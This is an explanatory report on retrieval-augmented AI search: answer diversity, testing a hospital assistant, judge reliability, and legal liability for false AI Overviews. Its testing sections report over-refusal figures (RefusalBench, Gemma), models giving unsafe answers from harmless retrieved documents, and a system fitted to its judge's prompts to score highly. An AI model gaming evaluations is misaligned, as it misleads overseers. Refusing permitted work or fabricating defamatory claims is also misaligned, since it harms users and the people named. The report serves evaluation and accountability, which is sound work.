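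After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and alternative economic systems and social or political change less often. For the largest models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy rose about 45-fold. This does not mean it appeared 45 times as often, since a rise from 10% to 83% of answers would change the odds by the same amount. The prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, which encourages a model to give the most familiar one.

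With retrieval, the evidence points the other way. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models on 155 topics with and without web pages. They split the responses into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated a diversity score:

D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. Ten equally common claims give a score of 10. If one claim makes up 91% of the total and the other nine make up 1% each, the score is about 1.6.

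The average diversity score was about 940 without retrieval and 1,600 with it. Diversity also increased in newer versions of most model families. The best system, based on GPT-5, scored 2,621, still below the top 40 Google results, which scored at least 3,110. Retrieval helped more for countries whose topics had more varied search results. The United States was among those that gained most, probably because the researchers searched from there. Wright and colleagues warn that retrieval could lose its advantage if AI-written text comes to dominate the sources.

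These scores combine answers to 200 prompts per topic, but a person may read only one. Neither study measured what people believe or what stories they pass on, so neither shows that cultural narratives are converging. Answers can also become more alike within a language while still differing between languages, as the tests on disputed territories showed.

### Which remedies could work?

None of these studies tested a remedy against the full loop. Provenance marks, such as labels or hidden statistical patterns called watermarks, would record how a text was produced. A search system could then exclude AI-written pages or rank them lower. But publishers have little reason to add a label that lowers their ranking. When Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 pages that Pangram had flagged, none disclosed AI use. A mark also can't show where an idea came from. If a writer gets a list of the best films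 from ChatGPT and describes the films in their own words, the article is human-written but still feeds the model's choices back to it.

Detection has the same blind spot and also makes mistakes. Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 400 texts in a controlled test, but each missed about 30% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Druck and Smith found that even one self-written article can start a collapse, so a detector that misses this many might only delay it. Excluding every AI-written page would also remove accurate ones, such as many of the well-made articles in the NAVER experiment.

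A search system could rank for diversity by removing near-duplicates and choosing pages that make different points. This would work on both human and AI text, and the findings of Wright and colleagues suggest that more varied sources lead to more varied answers. It can't help if every available page repeats the same claim, and it risks false balance when pages agree because the claim is true. Diversity is more useful for questions without a single right answer, such as which restaurants are best or what caused a war.

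Payment addresses the supply of writing more directly. The Wikimedia Foundation already charges companies such as Google and Meta for heavy use of its articles and limits access for some automated programs, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). These fees can replace lost donations, but they don't bring back readers who might have become editors. Earlier research cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggests that volunteers write partly because they have an audience.

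The two researchers also suggest paying sources according to their contribution to an answer, measured by the Shapley value. This is the average amount each source improves the answer, taken over every order in which the sources could be added. Suppose an original report and an AI rewrite contain the same facts, and either would make the answer worth $6. Whichever comes first adds $6 and the other adds nothing, so each receives $3. With nine rewrites, the original publisher would get only 60 cents. A payment scheme would therefore have to identify copies, or it would reward the mass production of AI-written pages at the expense of the people who did the reporting.

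## How should a system be tested, and do the remedies conflict?

An organisation needs to test a RAG system as a whole, because a safe model can give unsafe answers from harmless documents, and more elaborate retrieval can make a model less likely to report that it lacks an answer. The most informative tests compare the same model with and without retrieval, then change one component at a time. Some remedies conflict. Researchers have measured the conflict between declining to answer and being useful, but the case for the other conflicts discussed here rests mainly on argument.

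### Why separate scores are not enough

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. The rate was still 7.9% when automatic checks found nothing harmful in the retrieved paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 1% with harmless documents. In one case, a model turned a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, models added harmful information from their training despite instructions to use only the documents. All eleven models are old by current standards.

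A single accuracy score can also hide important differences. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, gave three models the same retrieved passages for 10,000 real Google queries. They counted a generator as successful if it declined to answer when retrieval failed, or answered correctly when retrieval succeeded:

G = 1 if (R = 0 and A = 1) or (R = 1, A = 0 and T = 1)

R is 1 if the passages contain everything needed, A is 1 if the model declines, and T is 1 if the answer is correct.

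| Model | Correct answers | Declined when retrieval failed | Generator success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

The three models look equal on accuracy, but Apertus nearly always answered, even when the retrieved passages were inadequate. The measure counts a correct answer as a failure if it came from what the model learned in training rather than from the passages. This suits a hospital that requires sourced advice, but not every product has that requirement.

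Extra retrieval steps can make a system less likely to acknowledge that it lacks an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 on features added after the document store's cut-off date. It ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. In 38 of them, one round of retrieval made the model significantly more likely to acknowledge that it lacked the answer. Allowing up to two more rounds made it significantly less likely to do so in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that search, where searching more often undid a correct refusal than corrected a failure to refuse.

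### Changing one thing at a time

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested why retrieval makes some answers unsafe. They asked five small open models harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the harmful answer and the fewest when they were unrelated, so longer input alone does not explain the problem. With documents on the same topic, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without retrieval, or less often, but Qwen 2.5 7B remained clearly less safe. The effect that An and colleagues found with harmless documents therefore seems to depend on the model.

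The same approach can locate ordinary errors. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieval. On average, only 22% of the 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and all 16 together covered a third of the statements a good answer needed. Retrieval lowered factual accuracy by up to 6%. Removing irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query raised Llama's score on one set of medical exam questions by 12%.

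A better retriever may not be enough, however. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) found that models still made errors on questions about a psychological therapy when they were given the authoritative passage.

A team can find the source of errors in its own system by running the same questions several times, first without documents, then with the correct passage supplied by hand, then with the real retriever, and finally with the reranker and any filters added. If the model fails with the correct passage, the problem is in the generator. If it fails only with the real retriever, the team should check the retriever.

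### A test plan for a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants to give its nurses an assistant that searches care guidelines and patient records. *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing* (Tu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse whose assistant retrieved a 2014 guideline on pressure injuries (skin and tissue damage from lying or sitting too long in one position). The nurse turned the patient every two hours, as the guideline advised, and missed early signs of a deep injury. According to Tu and colleagues, the newer edition calls for individual schedules and closer monitoring of high-risk or obese patients. They give no source for the case, so a wound-care specialist should check both editions before the hospital builds a test on it. The paper recommends source audits, version control and staff feedback, but does not set out a test.

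The hospital could begin with 40 questions about pressure injuries. *Aegis* (2026), which describes a lung cancer assistant, proposes including ordinary requests, ambiguous wording, irrelevant input and requests for a diagnosis that the assistant should not give. The hospital team would then ask every question with four versions of the document store.

| Guidelines in the store | What a good answer does |
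|---|---|
| Current edition only | Gives the current advice for this patient |
| Both editions | Gives the current advice and does not mix in the old rule |
| Outdated edition only | Warns that the guideline is old and refers the nurse to a specialist |
| Neither | Explains that it found no guideline and refers the nurse to a specialist |

The hardest case to handle is probably a store that holds only the outdated edition of a guideline, because nothing in the store shows that a newer one exists. The system would need each guideline's date and a rule for when to warn that it may be out of date.

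To check for unequal treatment, the team asks each question about three otherwise identical fictional patients: one with light skin, one with dark skin, and one with light skin and obesity. The answers should sometimes differ. Redness can be harder to see on dark skin, so a good answer would mention other signs, such as warmth or firmness. But the assistant should not treat the same injury as less urgent in one patient than in another.

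The privacy test plants fictional patient records in a separate copy of the system, so that they cannot enter real care. One record might describe a rare allergy in a patient on a ward that the test nurse has no permission to view. The team asks for the patient by name, asks general questions about the allergy, and tells the assistant to repeat its documents. A paraphrase of the record counts as a leak, and so does a web search that contains its details. A nurse with permission should get the allergy information, because withholding it could be dangerous. The team then deletes the record and asks again.

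For every answer, the log records the question, the user's role, the retrieved passages with their scores, the guideline edition, the model version and the full response. *Aegis* recommends storing most of these items together.

Two nurses then score each answer for accuracy and safety without knowing which version of the system produced it, and the wound-care specialist settles disagreements. The data protection officer reviews the planted records. Similarly, in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), seven clinicians from Britain's National Health Service assessed answers to 70 questions based on national guidelines. One reviewer per answer would be too few. The medical experts in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed well on whether a passage was relevant (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on whether a statement was correct (0.51).

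The test also needs enough questions. In *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026), two experts found no unsafe responses among ten. If n independent answers are all safe, the highest unsafe rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten answers this is 26%. To lower it to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 safe answers in a row. The plan above produces 480 answers (40 × 4 × 3), but they are variations on 40 questions, so they provide less evidence than 480 unrelated ones.

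Finally, nurses should use the assistant in simulated cases, including some where its advice is wrong. The nurse described by Tu and colleagues missed an injury after following the assistant, and testing only the assistant's answers can't show how often that would happen.

### Errors in the measurements

Many teams use a language model as the judge because reviewing hundreds of answers by hand is expensive. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters on answers from a policy assistant for students. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 1.44 for correctness, while people gave 1.24. Agreement on individual answers was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For whether answers stuck to the documents, the average scores were almost identical (1.67 and 1.63), but agreement was still only 0.40, so comparing averages alone can miss many disagreements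 about individual answers.

In one test by von Däniken and colleagues, a GPT-4o mini judge marked 52% to 57% of answers correct, while exact comparison with a reference answer gave 21%. Part of the gap arose because the exact comparison counted differences in articles or capital letters as mismatches, so "the Beatles" would not match "Beatles".

A team can correct an average if it knows how often its judge is wrong. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and passes 60% overall:

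true share of good answers = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%

The two error rates must be measured on answers that people have checked, and a poor automatic judge adds little information even when it rates many answers. When Von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 automatic judgments to 200 human-checked cases, the uncertainty range for the generator's success rate narrowed only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points.

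Other judges have done much better. In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a human audit changed the two main results by less than two points. The judge that Thakur and colleagues used matched the human majority on 96% of labels for whether a model had declined, denied the question's premise or tried to answer. A hospital would have to check the judge it uses on answers from its own system.

Developers can also fit a system to a fixed set of questions. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, gave a system the judge's prompts and the list of facts the judge would check for. The system scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on measures of relevance and citation support. When the researchers compared one of its reports with one from the ordinary version, they could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. Developers may also fit a system to the test without cheating, if they build it with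 the same prompts or model as the judge. The hospital should therefore keep some questions secret from the developers and replace them after use.

Counting refusals as successes can make a weak model look safe. Gemma 7B was among the safest models with retrieval in the tests by An and colleagues, but it refused 22% of harmless questions, while the others refused less than 5%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate refusals on safety grounds from those due to missing information. A model that refuses only because it lacks information may comply once someone adds the right document.

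Products can also change between tests. Suppose errors with retrieval fall from 12% to 8% after the hospital updates its guidelines, but errors without retrieval fall from 20% to 16% over the same period. The improvement is then more likely to come from a change in the model than from the new guidelines. Each question also needs several runs because, as Hagen and colleagues note, RAG systems tend to word their answers differently each time.

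### What existing benchmarks cover

The 2026 version of the survey by Zhou and colleagues includes TRC Bench, one of the broadest trustworthiness benchmarks for RAG. It tests 19 models on factual accuracy, robustness to irrelevant documents, fairness, transparency, citation quality and privacy, with 50 questions per area. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided repeating a false document's answer in 74% of cases but refused only 2% of requests for people's email addresses. GPT-5.4 avoided repeating the false answer in 56% of cases and refused 80% of the email requests. An average over all six areas would hide this difference. With 50 questions, the 74% figure also has a margin of error of about 12 points.

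| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TRC Bench | Six areas of trustworthiness | Bias other than gender bias, and whether the asker has a right to the data |
| RAG-Safety-Bench | Harmful requests in four retrieval conditions | Privacy, medical and legal advice, and the retriever |
| DeclineCraft | Whether models acknowledge missing knowledge | Subjects other than Minecraft, and the harm a wrong answer causes |

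TRC Bench scores privacy by how often a model refuses, so it would penalise an assistant that gave a colleague's work address to someone entitled to it. None of the three benchmarks measures what readers do with an answer. Ni and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate a chatbot as a whole, so although a good benchmark score can help a hospital choose a model, the hospital would still need to test its own system.

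### Where remedies conflict

**Refusing unsupported answers can make a system less useful.** *RefusalBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but wrongly refused more than 60% of answerable ones. At those rates, an assistant for nurses would correctly refuse about 96 of 100 unanswerable questions, but wrongly refuse more than 540 of 900 answerable ones. Nurses might then stop using it and rely on memory or a public chatbot.

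Better design can reduce this conflict. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that tells the model when a search has failed and why. This cut fabricated answers by 84% for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, without lowering accuracy on answerable questions. A real tool has to detect failed searches itself, and catching more of them means accepting more false alarms. The tool was of little use with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead.

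**Strict source lists and minority accounts.** A hospital that allows only official guidelines excludes unreliable blogs, but also a patient group's report that staff often miss early pressure injuries on dark skin. Hagen and colleagues discuss this tension between authority and diversity but do not measure it. They cite a French analysis in which ChatGPT drew on about 8 news outlets a day for a question about Gaza, while Google News offered about 45. These counts show that ChatGPT's selection was narrower, but not how many falsehoods a strict list would prevent or how many valid accounts it would exclude. The hospital could keep patient accounts in a separate, labelled collection that the assistant uses to raise concerns but not to recommend treatment.

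**Removing personal details and checking for unequal treatment.** If the hospital deletes age and ethnicity from its logs, it can't tell whether the assistant gives worse advice about older patients or those from a minority. Testing with the fictional patients in the test plan avoids this problem before launch, but it can't detect differences that arise only in real use, for example because nurses describe some patients in less detail. Keeping patient characteristics in a restricted file would let the hospital check for those differences, but in a small group even an age and a ward could identify someone. How much the two remedies conflict in practice would depend on the hospital's data.

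**Audit logs and users' privacy.** The log that lets investigators trace a bad answer would also record a nurse's question about their own needle injury. Deleting all logs after 30 days would protect the nurse, but a complaint about a pressure injury might come months later, after the logs were gone. This conflict, too, has been argued but not measured. The hospital could delete names and question texts after 30 days and keep the passage identifiers, guideline editions and model version for longer. Investigators could then find out that the assistant had used the 2014 guideline, but not who had asked or what they had asked.

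## Who answers in law for a harmful answer?

Courts have not settled whether a company is responsible for the answers its AI search product produces. In May 2026 a Munich court treated a false AI Overview as Google's own words. Four days later a Berlin court described Google's role quite differently in a trade mark case, and several US defamation claims are still pending. Competition authorities are dealing with a separate dispute over how Google may use publishers' pages, and the UK has already ordered changes.

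### Two accurate pages, one false answer

Suppose a newspaper reports that a court convicted Martin Keller, an accountant, of fraud. A charity's website names a different Martin Keller as its accountant. Someone asks an AI search product whether the charity's accountant is trustworthy. The retriever finds both pages, and the model writes that the charity's accountant has a conviction for fraud. The answer defames the second man even though both pages are accurate.

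| Who | What they did | Why they might deny responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper and the charity | Published accurate pages | Neither page connects the two men |
| The operator of the retriever | Selected both pages | Both matched the question |
| The developer of the model | Trained the model that merged the two men | It never saw this question or these pages |
| The company offering the product | Showed the answer to the public | No employee wrote or read it |
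| The user | Believed the answer and repeated it | It looked complete and cited two real pages |

Google fills the middle three roles for AI Overviews, so it is clear whom to sue. A charity or hospital that combines one company's model with another's search service would first have to find out which part failed.

### The Munich ruling

Two related publishing companies sued over a similar mix-up. When someone searched for the parent company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies, listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. According to the Munich regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), the first source the overview cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

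Google argued that it was only running a search engine that automatically displays other people's information, so it had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation. It said the publishers' complaint had not shown one. It added that the links showed readers that the content came from other sites, and that readers know to check AI answers. It also pointed to real customer complaints about the publishers on review sites.

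The court rejected the comparison with a list of links because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court also compared the overview to a magazine cover, whose publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. Since people rarely open the links in AI summaries, the court had good reason not to rely on readers to check the claims.

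Another argument was that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some investigation to recognise. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims. The second Martin Keller would face the same problem.

The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained in early February. Google first told them to use a different form and three weeks later asked for more information. In the meantime, a similar overview appeared. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the parent company with the unrelated business, so Google's system could evidently produce a more accurate answer.

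The ruling is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages, and this kind of order does not require proof of fault. Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), and maintains that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate.

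Techdirt warns that no company can guarantee error-free answers, so Google might withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if higher courts agree with the ruling. A chatbot company could not stop generating answers without withdrawing its whole product. The court was not persuaded by Google's claim that liability would make AI in search impossible, because Google had not substantiated it. A duty to act only after a complaint would also be much lighter than a duty to check every answer in advance, but the person harmed would first have to discover the false answer.

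### Why Berlin decided differently

In the Berlin case, a perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its brands. It argued that Google profited because makers of imitations buy advertising. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected the claim. Under trade mark law, the company had to show that Google controlled the use of the brand names and used them in its own commercial communication. The court found that Google did neither and only provided the technical means for presenting other sites' content.

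The outcomes are compatible, because the Munich overview contained false claims that appeared in none of its sources, while the Berlin answers summarised comparisons that other sites had made. The perfume company also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the Munich court stressed Google's influence over the algorithms and the Berlin court held that Google does not steer the text.

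Lawyers disagree about which approach will spread. The law firm SKW Schwarz sees one principle behind both rulings: a company loses the protection given to neutral intermediaries if the answer appears to be its own statement. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grunecker considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. It also cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat every output as written by the provider. This is weak support, since a code about transparency and risk management is unlikely to settle who is liable for a false statement.

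A user who provokes a harmful output can also share responsibility for it. In a copyright case from November 2025, now on appeal, LG München I (2025) held a model's operators responsible for infringing outputs because simple prompts had produced them. The court accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who deliberately provokes such an output. Merely asking whether an accountant is trustworthy is not deliberate provocation.

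### Defamation claims in the United States

The table shows where five US cases stood in autumn 2026. The first four entries come from 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, and the last comes from Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

| Case | Alleged false statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Ruling for OpenAI, May 2025 |
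| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021 | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist faced accusations of sexual assault | Pending; the court refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general was suing a solar company | Returned to a state court in January 2026; no reported ruling on liability |
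| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence | Pending; a judge let part of it proceed in September 2026 |

Only Walters v. OpenAI has produced a decision on liability. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT invented the accusation against Mark Walters. The court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the summary, and a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to prove negligence or any damage. The outcome might be different if readers believed a false answer and a company lost customers because of it. Wolf River claims it suffered $24.7 million in damage in 2024.

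James Keene's case closely resembles the invented one. His complaint alleges that an AI Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had a life sentence, although the article did not say this. Keene befriended a prisoner serving a life sentence, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*, so the system may have confused the two men. The complaint also alleges that similar statements continued into September 2026, long after Keene had alerted Google. No court has yet found these allegations to be true.

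US law makes damages for defamation hard to win. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. It is unclear whose knowledge counts when no person wrote the statement. Complaining to the company may help a plaintiff, because the company then knows about the error. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a more unusual theory from Robby Starbuck, which relies on chatbot output that allegedly incriminated the chatbot's maker. Such output would be poor evidence by itself, since it could also be a hallucination.

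Whether an answer is the service's own speech is also disputed under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Google's defence in Munich followed similar logic, which fits a quotation from a website much better than a sentence that no source contains.

Proving what an answer said can also be difficult. As the Berlin court noted, the system writes a new text for each search, so the same question may not produce the same falsehood again. 報新聞 therefore advises people to take a screenshot before they contact the company.

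### When the user is the one harmed

A customer who relies on a company's chatbot may have a simpler claim, because the company chose the chatbot to answer on its behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a case in which the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's rules did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated them correctly.

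Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The conversation took place in 2022, so the chatbot probably did not use RAG, but the reasoning would apply equally to a RAG system that retrieved an outdated policy. A company could not easily defend the answer by saying that the correct policy was one click away.

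Claims over medical advice raise harder questions about causation. In a pending lawsuit against OpenAI, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment until the pastor suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The patient in such a case would normally have to show that the advice caused the delay and that earlier care would have helped.

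### What the EU's rules require

The Digital Services Act (DSA) limits the liability of companies that host other people's content, as long as they act once they know it is illegal. The Munich court held that this protection did not cover Google's overview, because Google did more than host it. Even where this protection applies, the DSA allows national courts to order a company to stop a violation.

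The DSA also imposes duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. It designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023, and their duties began that August. At least once a year, they must assess risks such as those to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must also do so before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for independent audits. These duties cover AI Overviews because the feature is part of Google Search. The general rules of the DSA have applied to other online services since 17 February 2024.

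The EU AI Act deals mainly with disclosure, documentation and safety. Under the version adopted in 2024, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026, companies must tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text in a way machines can detect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving products already on the market until February 2027 to add these marks, so the deadline for those products depends on the outcome of that proposal.

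A correctly labelled answer can still be false. The Munich court noted that the AI Act would have added only a right to complain to a supervisory authority to the rights the publishers had under other laws. Data protection law did not help them either, because they were companies, but it could help a person like Keller.

### Competition proceedings

Publishers complain that Google uses its power in search to obtain material for AI answers without paying for it. If they blocked Google entirely, they would also lose their place in ordinary search results. They object both to the lost visits described earlier and to Google keeping its own advertising income. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, while Google's own search ads still appeared alongside the overviews.

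In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing their search ranking. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them refuse to have their content used for fine-tuning, a later stage of model training. It has nine months to comply, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). Google was already testing the opt-out with some British sites and planned to extend it worldwide.

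The CMA believes the opt-out will help publishers negotiate payment, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out* (2026). But a newspaper that opts out alone may gain little, because Google can write the overview from other sites and still show it above the newspaper's link. The newspaper would then lose the few clicks that citations bring and still lose traffic to the overview. It would have more bargaining power if many other publishers opted out too, or if it had reporting that Google could not find elsewhere.

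The European Commission has been investigating Google under competition law since 2025, partly because publishers could not keep their pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked publishers about Google's new opt-out in summer 2026, and that their answers may influence whether it accepts the opt-out as sufficient. In October, five French publisher groups submitted evidence from the July launch of AI Overviews in France. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

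In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, the European Commission found that Google ranked its own services, such as shopping and flight search, more favourably than competitors'. The decision concerns a different complaint and does not settle whether Google must pay publishers for AI answers.

A French press association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the content in AI Overviews. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the request to a July ruling against Meta. An order to pay would go further than the British opt-out, which leaves payment to negotiation.

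In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims over Google's AI Overviews on 30 September 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The claims were brought by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) explains that the companies had relied on an expectation about their dealings with Google, not an actual agreement. The judge found that the harm they described did not break antitrust law, but he did not deny that the overviews may reduce visits to websites.
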